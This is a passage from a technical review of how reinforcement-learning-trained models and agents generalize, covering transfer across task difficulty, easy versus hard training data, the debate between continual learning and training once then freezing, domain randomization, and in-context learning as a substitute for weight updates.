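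All of this training was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on worked solutions also left Chen and colleagues' models below their scores before fine-tuning, so some of the losses in distant bins may be general damage from fine-tuning. The results are a reason for caution about training on a narrow range of difficulty, but they do not show that reinforcement learning would cause the same losses.

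### Harder tasks, combined skills and new strategies

DELTA tests transfer after reinforcement learning. It extends OMEGA (2025), a set of 40 families of generated mathematics problems by some of the same researchers. Both benchmarks distinguish three kinds of test that go beyond training. Exploratory tests use harder versions of familiar problems, compositional tests combine skills that were trained separately, and transformative tests require a new strategy.

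For these tests, Sun and colleagues used problems about objects bouncing inside polygons. The model has to write a program that computes where each object will be at a given time, and it earns a reward only if the program passes every test case. Six families of problems cover different skills, such as handling a rotating container, gravity or several objects at once. In higher tiers, the containers are smaller and have more sides, and the objects move faster. In the gravity problems, for example, objects start at 200 to 400 metres per second in the Basic tier and 800 to 1,000 in the Hard tier.

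Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained for 300 steps on 6,000 Basic problems, 1,000 from each family. Its success rate in training stayed near zero for most of that time and then jumped to about 70% near step 200. It had the following success rates on new problems:

| Test problems | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85 |
| Easy | 50–75 |
| Medium | 15–50 |
| Hard | Below 10 |
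| Two skills combined, Basic tier | 60–70 |
| Special periodic motion | Near 0 |

DELTA defines a fourth harder tier, Extreme, but Sun and colleagues do not report the trained model's scores on it. Before training, the model solved almost none of the harder or combined problems, so training on Basic problems clearly taught it something that carried over to them.

Sun and colleagues did not train a specialist on the Medium or Hard tier, so it remains unclear how much of the decline from Basic to Hard is a failure of transfer. The harder problems were difficult for other models. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, fell from about 80% on Basic problems with several objects to about 10% on Medium ones, and most other models scored near zero on the Hard tier. A specialist score of 80% on Hard problems would suggest a much larger failure of transfer than a score of 10%.

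The results on combined skills are easier to interpret, because a success rate of 60–70% on unfamiliar combinations is good evidence of transfer regardless of what a specialist would have scored. OMEGA found much weaker transfer of this kind in mathematics. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can merge the code for a moving container with the code for gravity, whereas combining two mathematical skills may require a new line of reasoning.

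The periodic problems have special starting conditions that make an object repeat its path exactly. A fully accurate simulator should in principle handle these too, because the laws of motion are the same. The near-zero scores suggest that the model's programs were less general than their results on ordinary scenes implied. Training a model of the same size only on periodic problems would show whether it can learn to solve them.

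### Easy, hard or mixed training tasks

Researchers disagree about which training tasks best prepare a model for hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) found that training on easy questions did almost as well on a hard test as training on hard questions. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus et al., 2025) reported that training on the hardest examples gave the largest gains. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding et al., 2024) reported the best results when training and test difficulty matched.

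Kordi and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to measurement. Several earlier experiments used human ratings of difficulty, which may group questions that are easy for models with questions that are hard for them. Many also divided the data into only two or three groups. If a dataset is split into adjacent easy and hard halves, many "hard" test questions are only slightly harder than the training questions, and transfer looks better than it would between the first and tenth bins.

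The training method matters too. In supervised fine-tuning, the model can learn from a written solution to a problem that it would never solve by itself. With GRPO, it learns from a problem only if its attempts include both successes and failures. For $N$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$ of success, the chance of this is

$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

With 16 attempts per group, a problem that the model solves a fifth of the time is informative in 97% of groups, while one it solves once in a thousand attempts is informative in only 1.6%. Researchers could reasonably call both problems hard, but the first would be excellent for training and the second nearly useless. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that very easy problems can dominate training while the model's answers become less varied, which leaves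 less exploration for hard problems later.

If the lack of a signal is the obstacle, a richer signal should make difficulty matter less. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found this with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. Each student trained on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts, that it had never solved, or that were chosen at random. The students ended with nearly identical accuracy. The teacher's feedback was apparently useful even on problems that the teacher could not solve.

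The relation between the easy and hard tasks may matter more than the difference in difficulty. In the *POPE* experiment, the 256 easy problems had no particular connection to the 256 hard ones, and *POPE* concludes only that arbitrary easy problems fail to teach the exploration that hard ones require. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead rewrote hard problems in easier formats and fine-tuned the model on its correct answers. The model then did better on the original problems, and it improved more with formats that required it to generate more of the answer itself.

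Sun and colleagues have the most direct evidence. Before training a model on Manufactoria problems about colour sequences, they trained it on one of two other problem families of similar difficulty. After training on problems that involved matching patterns on the tape, the model reached near-complete mastery of the colour-sequence problems. After training on problems that involved treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers, its success rate on the colour-sequence problems stayed low. Difficulty alone cannot account for this difference, but it can be explained by the need to detect patterns, which the colour-sequence problems share with the pattern-matching ones.

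A similar relation may explain why training on easy Rubik's Cube scrambles helps with harder ones. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on cubes scrambled with few turns, such as three, could also solve some scrambled with four or five. Undoing one turn of a four-turn scramble leaves a three-turn scramble, so the hard task contains the easy one. Many hard mathematics problems do not contain easier training problems in this way.

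Tasks in the same interactive environment also have much in common. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard tasks by 60.1 points. The researchers think the agent learned how to operate in the environment, which helps at any difficulty. But training on hard tasks generally raised scores more, and training on easy tasks and then hard ones was usually best. In BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a gridworld, training in this order led to scores 2.0 points higher than training on easy tasks alone and 3.3 points higher than training on hard tasks alone.

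These results make it difficult to justify a general preference for either easy or hard data. Easy tasks seem most useful when they give a model its first successes and teach a skill that the hard tasks also need. Hard tasks become more useful once the model succeeds at some of them.

### Differences other than difficulty

Difficulty is only one measure of the distance between training and test, because two tasks can be equally difficult and still have little in common. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) sorts test problems by how far they are from the training problems. Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on nearby problems, but their scores converged as the problems became more distant. The same pattern appeared when the model had failed the training problems in all 32 attempts, once the comparison was between models that had improved equally on those problems.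 Transfer therefore fades with distance in reinforcement learning too, although Kordi and colleagues measured a gap in difficulty, which is a different kind of distance.

A test can also require an operation that training never taught. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to build binary search trees, which organize single numbers, but showed weak transfer to building k-d trees, which organize points in a plane. This fits DELTA's results, in which the model could combine skills it had learned but failed when it needed a new strategy.

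The same training can affect models differently. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning strengthens strategies that worked in training, which helps on tasks that need those strategies and hurts on tasks that need others. In a sample of 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. Models that favour different strategies at the start could respond differently to the same tasks, which may also explain some of the conflict over easy and hard data.

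The number of attempts a test allows also affects the size of a score gap, and can change whether training appears to have helped or harmed a model. On a planning task called BoxNet, the Gemma model solved fewer problems on the first attempt after its mathematics training, but more within 1,024 attempts.

Changing how a problem is written can hinder a model more than making the problem harder. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave models planning problems in which some steps can happen at the same time and others have to wait. The models had to find the shortest total time, which is set by the longest chain of dependent steps. Lin and colleagues wrote the same problems in ordinary language, as graphs and as computer code, so the same procedure solved all three versions.

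When models were trained on simpler problems and tested on more complex ones in the same form, GRPO helped most, and every other training method helped except fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. When models were trained on graphs or code and tested on problems in ordinary language, the training often didn't transfer, and scores sometimes fell. For instance, after training on graphs, a small Qwen model just added up the times of all the steps in a problem in ordinary language.

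The difficulty of the language problems cannot explain this failure, because the same small model solved 54% of them after 40 steps of training on ordinary language and 70% after 80 steps. However, a model trained for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language reached 78%, eight points higher than the model trained for 80 steps on language alone. Training on graphs did little for the language problems by itself, but it made later training on language more effective.

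## The case for agents that never stop learning

In Lin and colleagues' planning experiments, training on graphs did little to improve the model's performance on problems in ordinary language until the model also trained on language. A test between the two stages would have missed the benefit, because it would have measured what the model could already do rather than how well it would learn from the language training. Supporters of continual learning regard the ability to keep learning as central to intelligence. They object to freezing an agent's weights, and therefore to tests that require frozen weights.

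The best known of them is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning. *Interview with Rich Sutton on Continuous Learning*, DataFunTalk's secondhand summary of a podcast, reports that Sutton uses "transient learning" to mean training a model on a fixed dataset and then freezing it, though the exact phrase may not be his. The slides *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, by Sutton, Dohare and colleagues, use "one-time learning" instead.

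"Transient" has other meanings in this field. Transient non-stationarity is a temporary change in the data during training, such as the drift that an agent's own improvement causes and that fades as its policy settles. It can occur whether or not anyone freezes the agent afterwards. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides an agent into a transient part that adapts quickly to new situations and a permanent part that learns slowly and retains what it learns. Such an agent is a continual learner, so "transient" there means almost the opposite of what it means in "transient learning".

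### What Sutton and Javed object to

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the term "continual learning" should be unnecessary: "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase."

Javed and Sutton both accept training before release. Javed is content with any amount of it, and says the disagreement is about what happens afterwards, when people use a large language model and its weights stay the same. Sutton sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning. He expects future robots to start as copies of an experienced robot and continue learning from there.

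The interviewers objected that current assistants already remember facts about their users and learn from context. Javed replied that new text changes the model's state, but that the model learned during training how to respond to such states. He accepted that some information can stay in the state, as long as the weights can change too. His example is people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of the body's position. They cannot walk at first, but can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

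A robot with frozen weights could receive a message that its position sensors had failed, but it could then walk by sight only if its training had prepared it to. Javed wants a system that can replace even the most basic parts of a skill when they stop working. The human example shows that such learning is possible, but it doesn't show that an artificial system would need new weights to do it if its memory were good enough.

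The interviewers also mentioned self-driving cars trained mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to find and correct the simulator's errors, whereas an agent that learned its own model of the world could correct that model itself. Sutton added that any simulator leaves out most of what matters, such as the wear in a particular robot's motors or what other people are thinking.

### The big world argument

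Sutton and Javed's reason for expecting these omissions is the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes, is that agents are often "orders of magnitude smaller" than the environments in which they make decisions. Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute, summarizes a talk in which Javed drew the consequence that the agent cannot represent the optimal policy. The full argument for continual learning has four steps:

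1. The world is far more complex than the agent.
2. The agent therefore cannot hold the best response to every situation, so any policy it has is an approximation.
3. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.
4. As the agent moves through the world, it does best by continually adjusting its approximation.

Sutton supports the claim about size by noting that the world contains other agents. Javed adds that two equally complex systems cannot fully model each other. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a related point about a single agent. Since the agent is part of its environment, an exact model of the environment would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself.

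These arguments rule out a perfect model of everything, but an agent may not need one for its task. The left-hand rule, for example, takes a few lines of code and solves loop-free mazes of any size. The size of the best policy is therefore what matters, and it can be small even in an enormous world.

More computing power might also let agents catch up with the world's complexity. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of reality. If that is right, agents trained in learned simulators might eventually transfer to the real world without further learning. Proponents of the big world hypothesis reply that the world itself becomes more complex as computing power grows.

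*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) analyses this race in a mathematical model of a decision-maker with limited memory. If memory grows faster than the complexity of the world, the smallest achievable loss falls to zero. If it grows no faster, the decision-maker eventually ignores almost all possible states of the world, however large its memory becomes. Which case applies depends on how fast each is growing, rather than on their current sizes. The argument in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* does not depend on these growth rates, because the agent it studies is constrained by being part of its environment, whatever its capacity.

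Even if every policy is an approximation, some leave little to improve. The deeper CoinRun network trained on unlimited levels solved 98% of new levels, so further learning could have added at most two percentage points on levels from that generator. Sutton expects the approximations to be severe in the real world. Severe approximation is plausible for an agent that deals with people or markets, but it has to be shown for each task.

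A simple example shows why location can matter. Suppose a building has thousands of junctions and its walls never move. The reward is always on the left in some wings and always on the right in the others. All the wings look alike, and after each junction the agent has a 1% chance of crossing into a wing of the other kind. In the long run, always turning left succeeds half the time, as does always turning right. Another agent repeats its last turn if that turn led to the reward and switches sides otherwise. It fails only at the first junction after a crossing, so it succeeds 99% of the time.

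Adjusting nearly doubles the success rate, even though nothing in the building changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite a similar result from a 2007 experiment by Sutton and others. In an unchanging environment that the agent could not fully observe, an agent that kept adjusting did better than one that settled on a fixed solution.

The benefit depends on the agent's limits. If the wings had different wallpaper and the agent had room to remember which side went with each, a fixed policy could succeed every time. The benefit also depends on how long the agent stays in one kind of wing and how reliable its feedback is. If $p$ is the chance of a crossing and $q$ is the chance that the agent receives a false report about whether it found the reward, the adjusting agent's success rate is

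$$(1-p)(1-q)+pq$$

With $p=0.01$ and accurate reports, this is 99%. If a fifth of the reports are false, it falls to 79%, although an agent that averaged several reports would do better. If half the reports are false, or if the agent crosses after half the junctions, adjusting does no better than always turning left.

So the first three steps support the fourth only under certain conditions. They also don't specify what has to change inside the agent. A program with fixed code and a small memory could follow the rule "repeat after success, change after failure" forever, without changing any weights.

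### Learning as a search

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give the idea of an agent that never stops learning a precise meaning. A history $h$ is the sequence of everything the agent has done and observed so far. An agent is a function from histories to probabilities of actions:

$$\lambda:\mathcal{H}\to\Delta(\mathcal{A})$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of possible histories and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ is the set of probability distributions over actions. This definition covers all of the agent's behaviour, including anything it will learn later. For Abel and colleagues, an agent is therefore a policy that takes the whole history as input.

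To separate learning from the rest of this behaviour, they choose a set of simpler agents called a basis, $\Lambda_B$. A learning rule $\sigma$ picks one member of the basis after each history, and the agent acts as that member would:

$$\lambda(h)=\sigma(h)(h)$$

For a neural network, the basis might contain every possible setting of the weights, with gradient descent as the learning rule that moves from one setting to another. Learning is then a search through the basis. The search ends if, after some history that can occur, the agent behaves like a single member of the basis forever. A continual learning agent is one whose search never ends.

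A problem is a continual reinforcement learning problem if all of the best agents are continual learning agents. "Best" refers to whatever measure of performance the designer has chosen, such as average reward.

In the building, let the basis contain just two members, "always left" and "always right". The adjusting agent might switch between them as follows:

| Junction | Side with the reward | Basis member in use | Reward found |
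|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Always left | Yes |
| 2 | Left | Always left | Yes |
| 3 | Right | Always left | No |
| 4 | Right | Always right | Yes |
| 5 | Right | Always right | Yes |

After each junction, the agent knows which side had the reward. Because a crossing is unlikely, no other rule can beat the agent's long-run success rate of 99%. An agent that settled on either member of the basis would succeed only half the time from then on. So none of the best agents ever settles, which makes the building a continual reinforcement learning problem by this definition.

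Abel and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action. Their gridworld had ten versions with different walls and rewards, and at each step it had a 0.1% chance of switching to another version. The agent could see its position but not which version it was in. One learner always adjusted its values by the same proportion of each new error, while the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the learner that never stopped earned a higher average reward.

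Abel and colleagues call this conclusion unsurprising, since they built the gridworld so that no fixed policy could remain the best. The experiment illustrates their definition but gives little evidence of how common such environments are. They also describe an agent that has to label a stream of objects. The best agent can find the right classifier and stop learning if one classifier is right throughout, but it may have to keep switching classifiers if the correct labels keep changing.

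### Fixed weights with a memory

Whether the building is a continual reinforcement learning problem depends on the basis. Suppose the basis instead contains every fixed rule that picks the next turn based on the agent's last turn and its result. There are four combinations of turn and result, and each rule assigns left or right to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. One of them is "repeat after success, change after failure". An agent can adopt that rule and never switch to another. The building, the agent and its behaviour are the same as before, but this is no longer a continual reinforcement learning problem.

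Abel and colleagues prove that this is nearly always possible. Unless the available agents consist only of the basis and the optimal agents, some other basis produces the same agents but turns the problem into one where a best agent can stop searching.

They deny that this makes the definition empty, and suspect that any definition of learning or convergence must rest on some arbitrary reference point. They add that designers do not choose the basis freely in practice, because hardware limits the size of the network and the algorithm has to be efficient.

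This defence works well for comparing two ways of updating the same network, but less well for deciding whether an agent should adapt through its weights or its memory. A frozen language model has stopped searching if the basis contains all its possible weight settings, however much new text it receives. The same model can count as a continual learner if the basis contains only responses that ignore earlier text, provided that its memory keeps changing how it responds.

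The recurrent agents in *RL²* can also be classed as either transient or continual learners. Calling them transient assumes that only changes to the weights count as learning. Relative to a basis of memoryless policies, an *RL²* agent that kept running and adjusting its behavior would be a continual learner.

Behdin and colleagues accept in principle that in-context adaptation can count as a continual learning rule if the context is part of the agent's internal state. They doubt whether a limited context can support enough exploration and enable the agent to work out which earlier actions led to a reward. Javed similarly objects that context mostly draws on responses the model has already learned. Both objections are claims about what memory can achieve, so choosing a definition of continual learning can't establish them.

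### Change after deployment

Behdin and colleagues apply the argument to deployed agents. They use the term "train-then-fix" for the usual practice, in which an agent stops learning once it is deployed. Many of the field's famous systems followed it, including TD-Gammon in backgammon, AlphaGo in Go and the controllers of stratospheric balloons. Behdin and colleagues think these systems succeeded without further learning because their environments were stable or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was short or limited in scope.

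Their claim covers only agents in what they call measurable deployment. Such an agent cannot find or represent the best policy with the capacity, data and time available, but it continues to receive a reward signal that it can trust. Under those conditions, they argue, an agent that ignores the signal performs worse than it could. The claim does not cover a checkers program that plays the moves researchers have proved are best, because that program cannot raise its win rate by learning.

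They reject the Markov decision process as a model of this situation because it encourages researchers to look for one optimal policy and stop. They instead use a history process, in which the next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent cannot reset the environment, and because its history only gets longer, it can never have the same history twice.

This does not by itself mean that the agent has to keep learning. On its fiftieth visit to a junction, an agent has a longer history than on its first, but the best turn may be the same. A history process can also describe an ordinary Markov decision process, so it permits endless change without implying it. The case for continual learning rests on the four kinds of change that Behdin and colleagues expect after deployment. Some of these would not be distribution shifts under the definition that Wibowo and colleagues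 use:

| Source of change | Example | Is it a distribution shift by Wibowo and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | A recommendation system changes what its users like | No, if users still respond to recommendations by the same rule |
| Outside events | Hardware ages, or demand varies with the season | Yes for new wear; no for a seasonal cycle that was already operating |
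| New goals | A company changes its priorities or safety rules | Yes, in the reward mechanism |
| Novel situations | A rare and very costly event occurs for the first time | No, if the event was always possible |

An agent can do badly in any of these cases, whether or not they count as distribution shifts, but not all of them require continual learning. A fixed policy that receives the date as an input can handle a seasonal cycle if its training covered a full year. A rare disaster may do its damage before the agent can learn from it. Gradual wear is a stronger example, because a robot arm that repeats one task for years may slowly change until it responds quite differently to the same commands. Behdin and colleagues simulated this with a pendulum whose joint friction increased over time. The frozen policy eventually failed, while the continual learner maintained its performance.

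Many companies already deal with such changes by retraining their models from time to time. Behdin and colleagues illustrate the result as a sawtooth pattern in which performance declines to a minimum that people have set, retraining restores it, and the decline begins again. They accept that periodic retraining is also a learning rule, but they object that people usually decide when and how it happens, even though the agent might find a better moment or a better update.

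This makes the disagreement partly one of degree. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that Behdin and colleagues present as a success for continual learning, gathers data for 1.5 to 2 hours between updates. Javed also counts it as continual learning, but he considers it inefficient to pool data from many users. He would like to teach his own copy of a model something specific. A company that retrains its model every month differs from Cursor mainly in how often it updates and how much of the process it has automated.

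Behdin and colleagues also concede that feedback can be rare, late or wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner may have precise measurements of its performance in the factory but almost none in a home. A failing sensor can give the agent misleading data to learn from. The two conditions of measurable deployment exclude such cases, and how many real-world cases meet them is an empirical question. Click-through rates and revenue, for example, are easy to record but may be poor measures of what users want.

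They argue that a frozen policy is not a safe alternative because it either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. Their argument shows that a frozen policy needs maintenance, but not that automatic updates are safer. A company can test a retrained policy before releasing it, while an agent that learns continually may have changed since its last test.

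### What a test on a frozen agent leaves out

Suppose two agents use the same rule in the building. One stores its current preference, left or right, in its weights and updates them after each junction. The other has fixed weights and stores its preference in memory. In use, they make the same turns and succeed 99% of the time. A tester then freezes their weights. The first agent keeps whichever side it preferred at that moment, and its long-run success rate drops to 50%. The second still succeeds 99% of the time. If the tester also clears the memory before each junction, as many tests do before each level, the second agent drops to 50% too.

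The frozen test therefore gives very different scores to two agents that perform equally well in use. It accurately measures what each agent can do once frozen, but freezing removes the ability that made the first agent successful.

Agents with the same frozen score may differ in how well they will learn. In Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, Sutton said that deep networks find internal representations that are good enough to fit the training set but not good for learning. With a good representation, he said, new data lead to the right adjustments and leave other knowledge intact. Two networks could answer every test question identically and still differ in this way, and only further training would reveal the difference.

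How much this matters depends on how long the agent will be in use. Suppose one agent solves 80% of unfamiliar mazes and never improves. Another starts at 60% and gains half a percentage point with each maze until it reaches 95%. In a frozen test at the start, the first agent scores 20 points higher. It is also the better choice for a job of 20 mazes, where the second would average about 65%. But after about 83 mazes the second agent has solved more in total, and over 1,000 mazes it averages 94%.

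Supporters of continual learning see the frozen test as part of a wider problem with the foundations of reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that several of these foundations work against continual learning, including the Markov decision process, the focus on optimal policies and the use of expected total reward as the main measure of performance. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme Sutton co-wrote, the agent learns at every time step. It may learn more slowly about parts of the environment that seem stable and speed up when they begin to change. A test that stops all learning cannot show whether an agent adjusts its learning speed well.

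*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a small agent cannot store everything there is to know about a much larger world. Behdin and colleagues want benchmarks that build on this proposal, in which extra capacity always helps and no agent of finite size can finish learning. Such a benchmark could show which agents are best at continual learning, but not that real tasks require it, because the designers would have built that requirement into the benchmark.

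## The case for training once and freezing the agent

Real tasks may not need an agent that keeps learning. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes roughly this view of language models in *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks AI can get most of the way to its largest effects without continual learning, though Anthropic is working on it and he sees a good chance of success within a year or two.

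### A policy that is good enough

Behdin and colleagues accept that a fixed policy is enough when an agent can represent the best policy and find it with the time and data available, as in checkers. They also allow a looser standard, which counts an agent as having stopped searching if it stays within a small distance of one policy. This standard suits the many jobs where a range of performance is acceptable.

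Continual learning also lowers an agent's success rate if the agent has to keep trying actions that look worse. Suppose a frozen agent succeeds 98% of the time. A continual learner has found a perfect policy, but it spends 5% of its attempts on alternatives that succeed half the time. Its success rate is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 50% = 97.5%, so the frozen agent does better for as long as the environment stays the same. If the frozen agent succeeded only 90% of the time, the learner would be the better choice.

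The big world hypothesis limits the case for freezing an agent but doesn't refute it. Freezing is still justified if the policy's shortfall in performance matters less than the drawbacks of further learning.

### Training on many simulated worlds

A designer who cannot reproduce the real world in a simulator can instead train the agent on a wide range of simulated worlds. In domain randomization, the simulator's settings change at random during training, and the agent has to cope with all of them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hoped that the real world would then look like "just another variation".

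Researchers trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, the simulator picked new lights, new textures for the table, floor, robot and objects, up to ten distracting objects, and a new camera position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 centimetres. The textures were simple random patterns that did not look realistic. On 480 images from a real webcam, the average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on simulated images. In most cases, the network did as well without any training on real photographs as with it.

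*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes how other researchers extended the method from images to physics. One group randomized mass, friction, damping and delays during training, and its robot could then push real objects without further training. OpenAI widened the randomization ranges as its policy improved, and its robot hand learned to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube.

*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) gives the underlying assumption in mathematical form. If $\phi$ stands for the settings that distinguish one world from another, and $P_{\text{DR}}$ is the distribution of settings in training, the assumption is

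$$P_{\text{DR}}(\phi_{\text{real}})>0$$

The real world's settings must be among those that can occur in training, which gives them an overlap of 1. *World Models* (2026) cites a proof that transfer can succeed under mild conditions of this kind.

The assumption can still be hard to meet. If each of 20 independent settings has a 95% chance of falling within its training range, all 20 do so only 36% of the time. Wider ranges improve the odds, but *Physical AI* (2026) warns that overly wide ones waste a network's capacity. No range covers an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as loose gears or wear. In an example from He and Xu, randomized physics was not enough for a four-legged robot, and its designers also had to improve the simulator's model of the motors.

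Amodei makes a similar case for broad training in language models. As he recalls, GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalize well to other text, whereas GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to generalize. He expects the same result in reinforcement learning when the training tasks spread from mathematics contests to code and other work. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomization more directly by training language models that use software tools on examples with noisy text, temporary errors and irrelevant tools.

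Patel is sceptical of this approach. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes companies that build training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel, and argues that a system close to human-like learning would not need them. Amodei replies that the environments are meant to produce general ability, not to cover every skill.

Sutton and Javed object that any simulator leaves out most of the world. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Experts would have to work out what training data the drone needed, unless it could learn from its own experience.

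This objection refutes the claim that training can cover everything, but a small simulator may still cover one job. Tobin and colleagues used a crude renderer that left out most of what a real room contains, and their detector still worked. Wear is harder to cover because it develops after the agent is released. Designers can include the friction of a worn joint in the training range, but only if they foresee it.

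Training on real data can improve a robot that was first trained in simulation. He and Xu cite a robot that grasped real objects 70% of the time after training in simulation and 91% after further training on 5,000 real grasps. This favours some training in the real world, but the designers could still freeze the robot afterwards.

### How fixed weights can learn

A policy that has to work in many environments may be a compromise. If a robot cannot tell whether the floor is slippery, it has to walk cautiously on every floor. With a memory, it can work out which kind of floor it is on and adjust.

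Meta-learning trains a system to become better at learning. In *RL²*, a slow learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the network can carry out a fast one in its memory. Training works as follows:

1. The simulator draws a task, such as a maze, and the network starts with a blank memory.
2. At each step, the network receives its observation, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal that shows whether the attempt has ended. It updates its memory and chooses an action.
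3. When an attempt ends, the agent starts the same task again but keeps its memory.
4. After a fixed number of attempts, the simulator clears the memory and draws another task.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the attempts at a task.

If $h_t$ is the memory, $d_t$ the signal that an attempt has ended and $\theta$ the weights, the memory update and the training objective are

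$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1},R_t,d_t),\qquad J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_{t+1}\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of tasks and the sum runs over every attempt at task $M$. A detour that earns nothing in the first attempt can therefore pay off if it reveals where the goal is. Training encourages useful exploration without anyone having to program it, and the agent can go on exploring new tasks after its weights are fixed.

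One test used simulated slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The agent chose a machine at each step and tried to win as often as possible. The comparison method, the Gittins index, is optimal in theory for a closely related problem.

| Machines | Choices | Wins at random | Wins with Gittins index | Wins with *RL²* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
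| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the hardest case, the learned method achieved 88% of the Gittins index's advantage over random choice. A network of the same design matched the index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning rather than a lack of memory.

The maze agents trained with two attempts at each maze and learned to use the experience of one earlier attempt, but further attempts did not shorten their routes. In small test mazes, their successful attempts averaged 52 steps the first time, 39 the second, and about 43 or 44 from the third to the fifth.

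*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the robotics company Skild AI, combined a longer memory with very broad domain randomization. The researchers trained one policy on randomly generated legged and wheeled robots, then tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on. On a scale from 0 to 1 for progress towards a goal, it averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Specialist policies, each trained on one of the ten robots, averaged 0.99. A policy with an older type of memory scored 0.37 after the same training, so the design of the memory made a large difference.

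The policy also controlled real robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it began to walk on the other three legs, although its training had included no such damage. This is close to what Javed wants from an agent whose body changes. However, Liu and colleagues calculate that a six-layer network of this kind has a memory of at most about 18 seconds, which is long enough to detect a locked knee but too short to build up a skill over weeks.

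### Context as a substitute for new weights

A language model's context works much like the memory in *RL²*, but nobody had to design a special training objective for it. Dwarkesh Patel observes in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that the ability to learn in context emerged from training on long sequences.

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that a language model does not change when something unexpected happens. Patel answered that a model can abandon a wrong approach halfway through a mathematics problem and start again. In his later written response, Patel adds that longer contexts, or models that fine-tune themselves, might more or less reproduce continual learning. But he also calls continuous learning from the environment "obviously necessary for true AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so he only partly supports the case for frozen weights.

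Amodei says that a new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context. He considers learning in context somewhat weaker and shorter-term than human learning on the job, but he thinks that it and broad training together "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in 2025 that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thinks models lack the relevant records more than the ability to learn from them, because hardly anyone has collected all the context of their job in a form a model can read. He expects that giving models more context and better retrieval will look indistinguishable from continual learning.

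Context length is an obstacle. If a million tokens hold about a week's reading, six months of reading would take 26 million. Patel told Amodei that people report worse performance with very long contexts. Amodei considers this an engineering problem that may arise when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it later offers to users. The *RL²* agents had a similar difficulty when they were given more attempts than they had in training.

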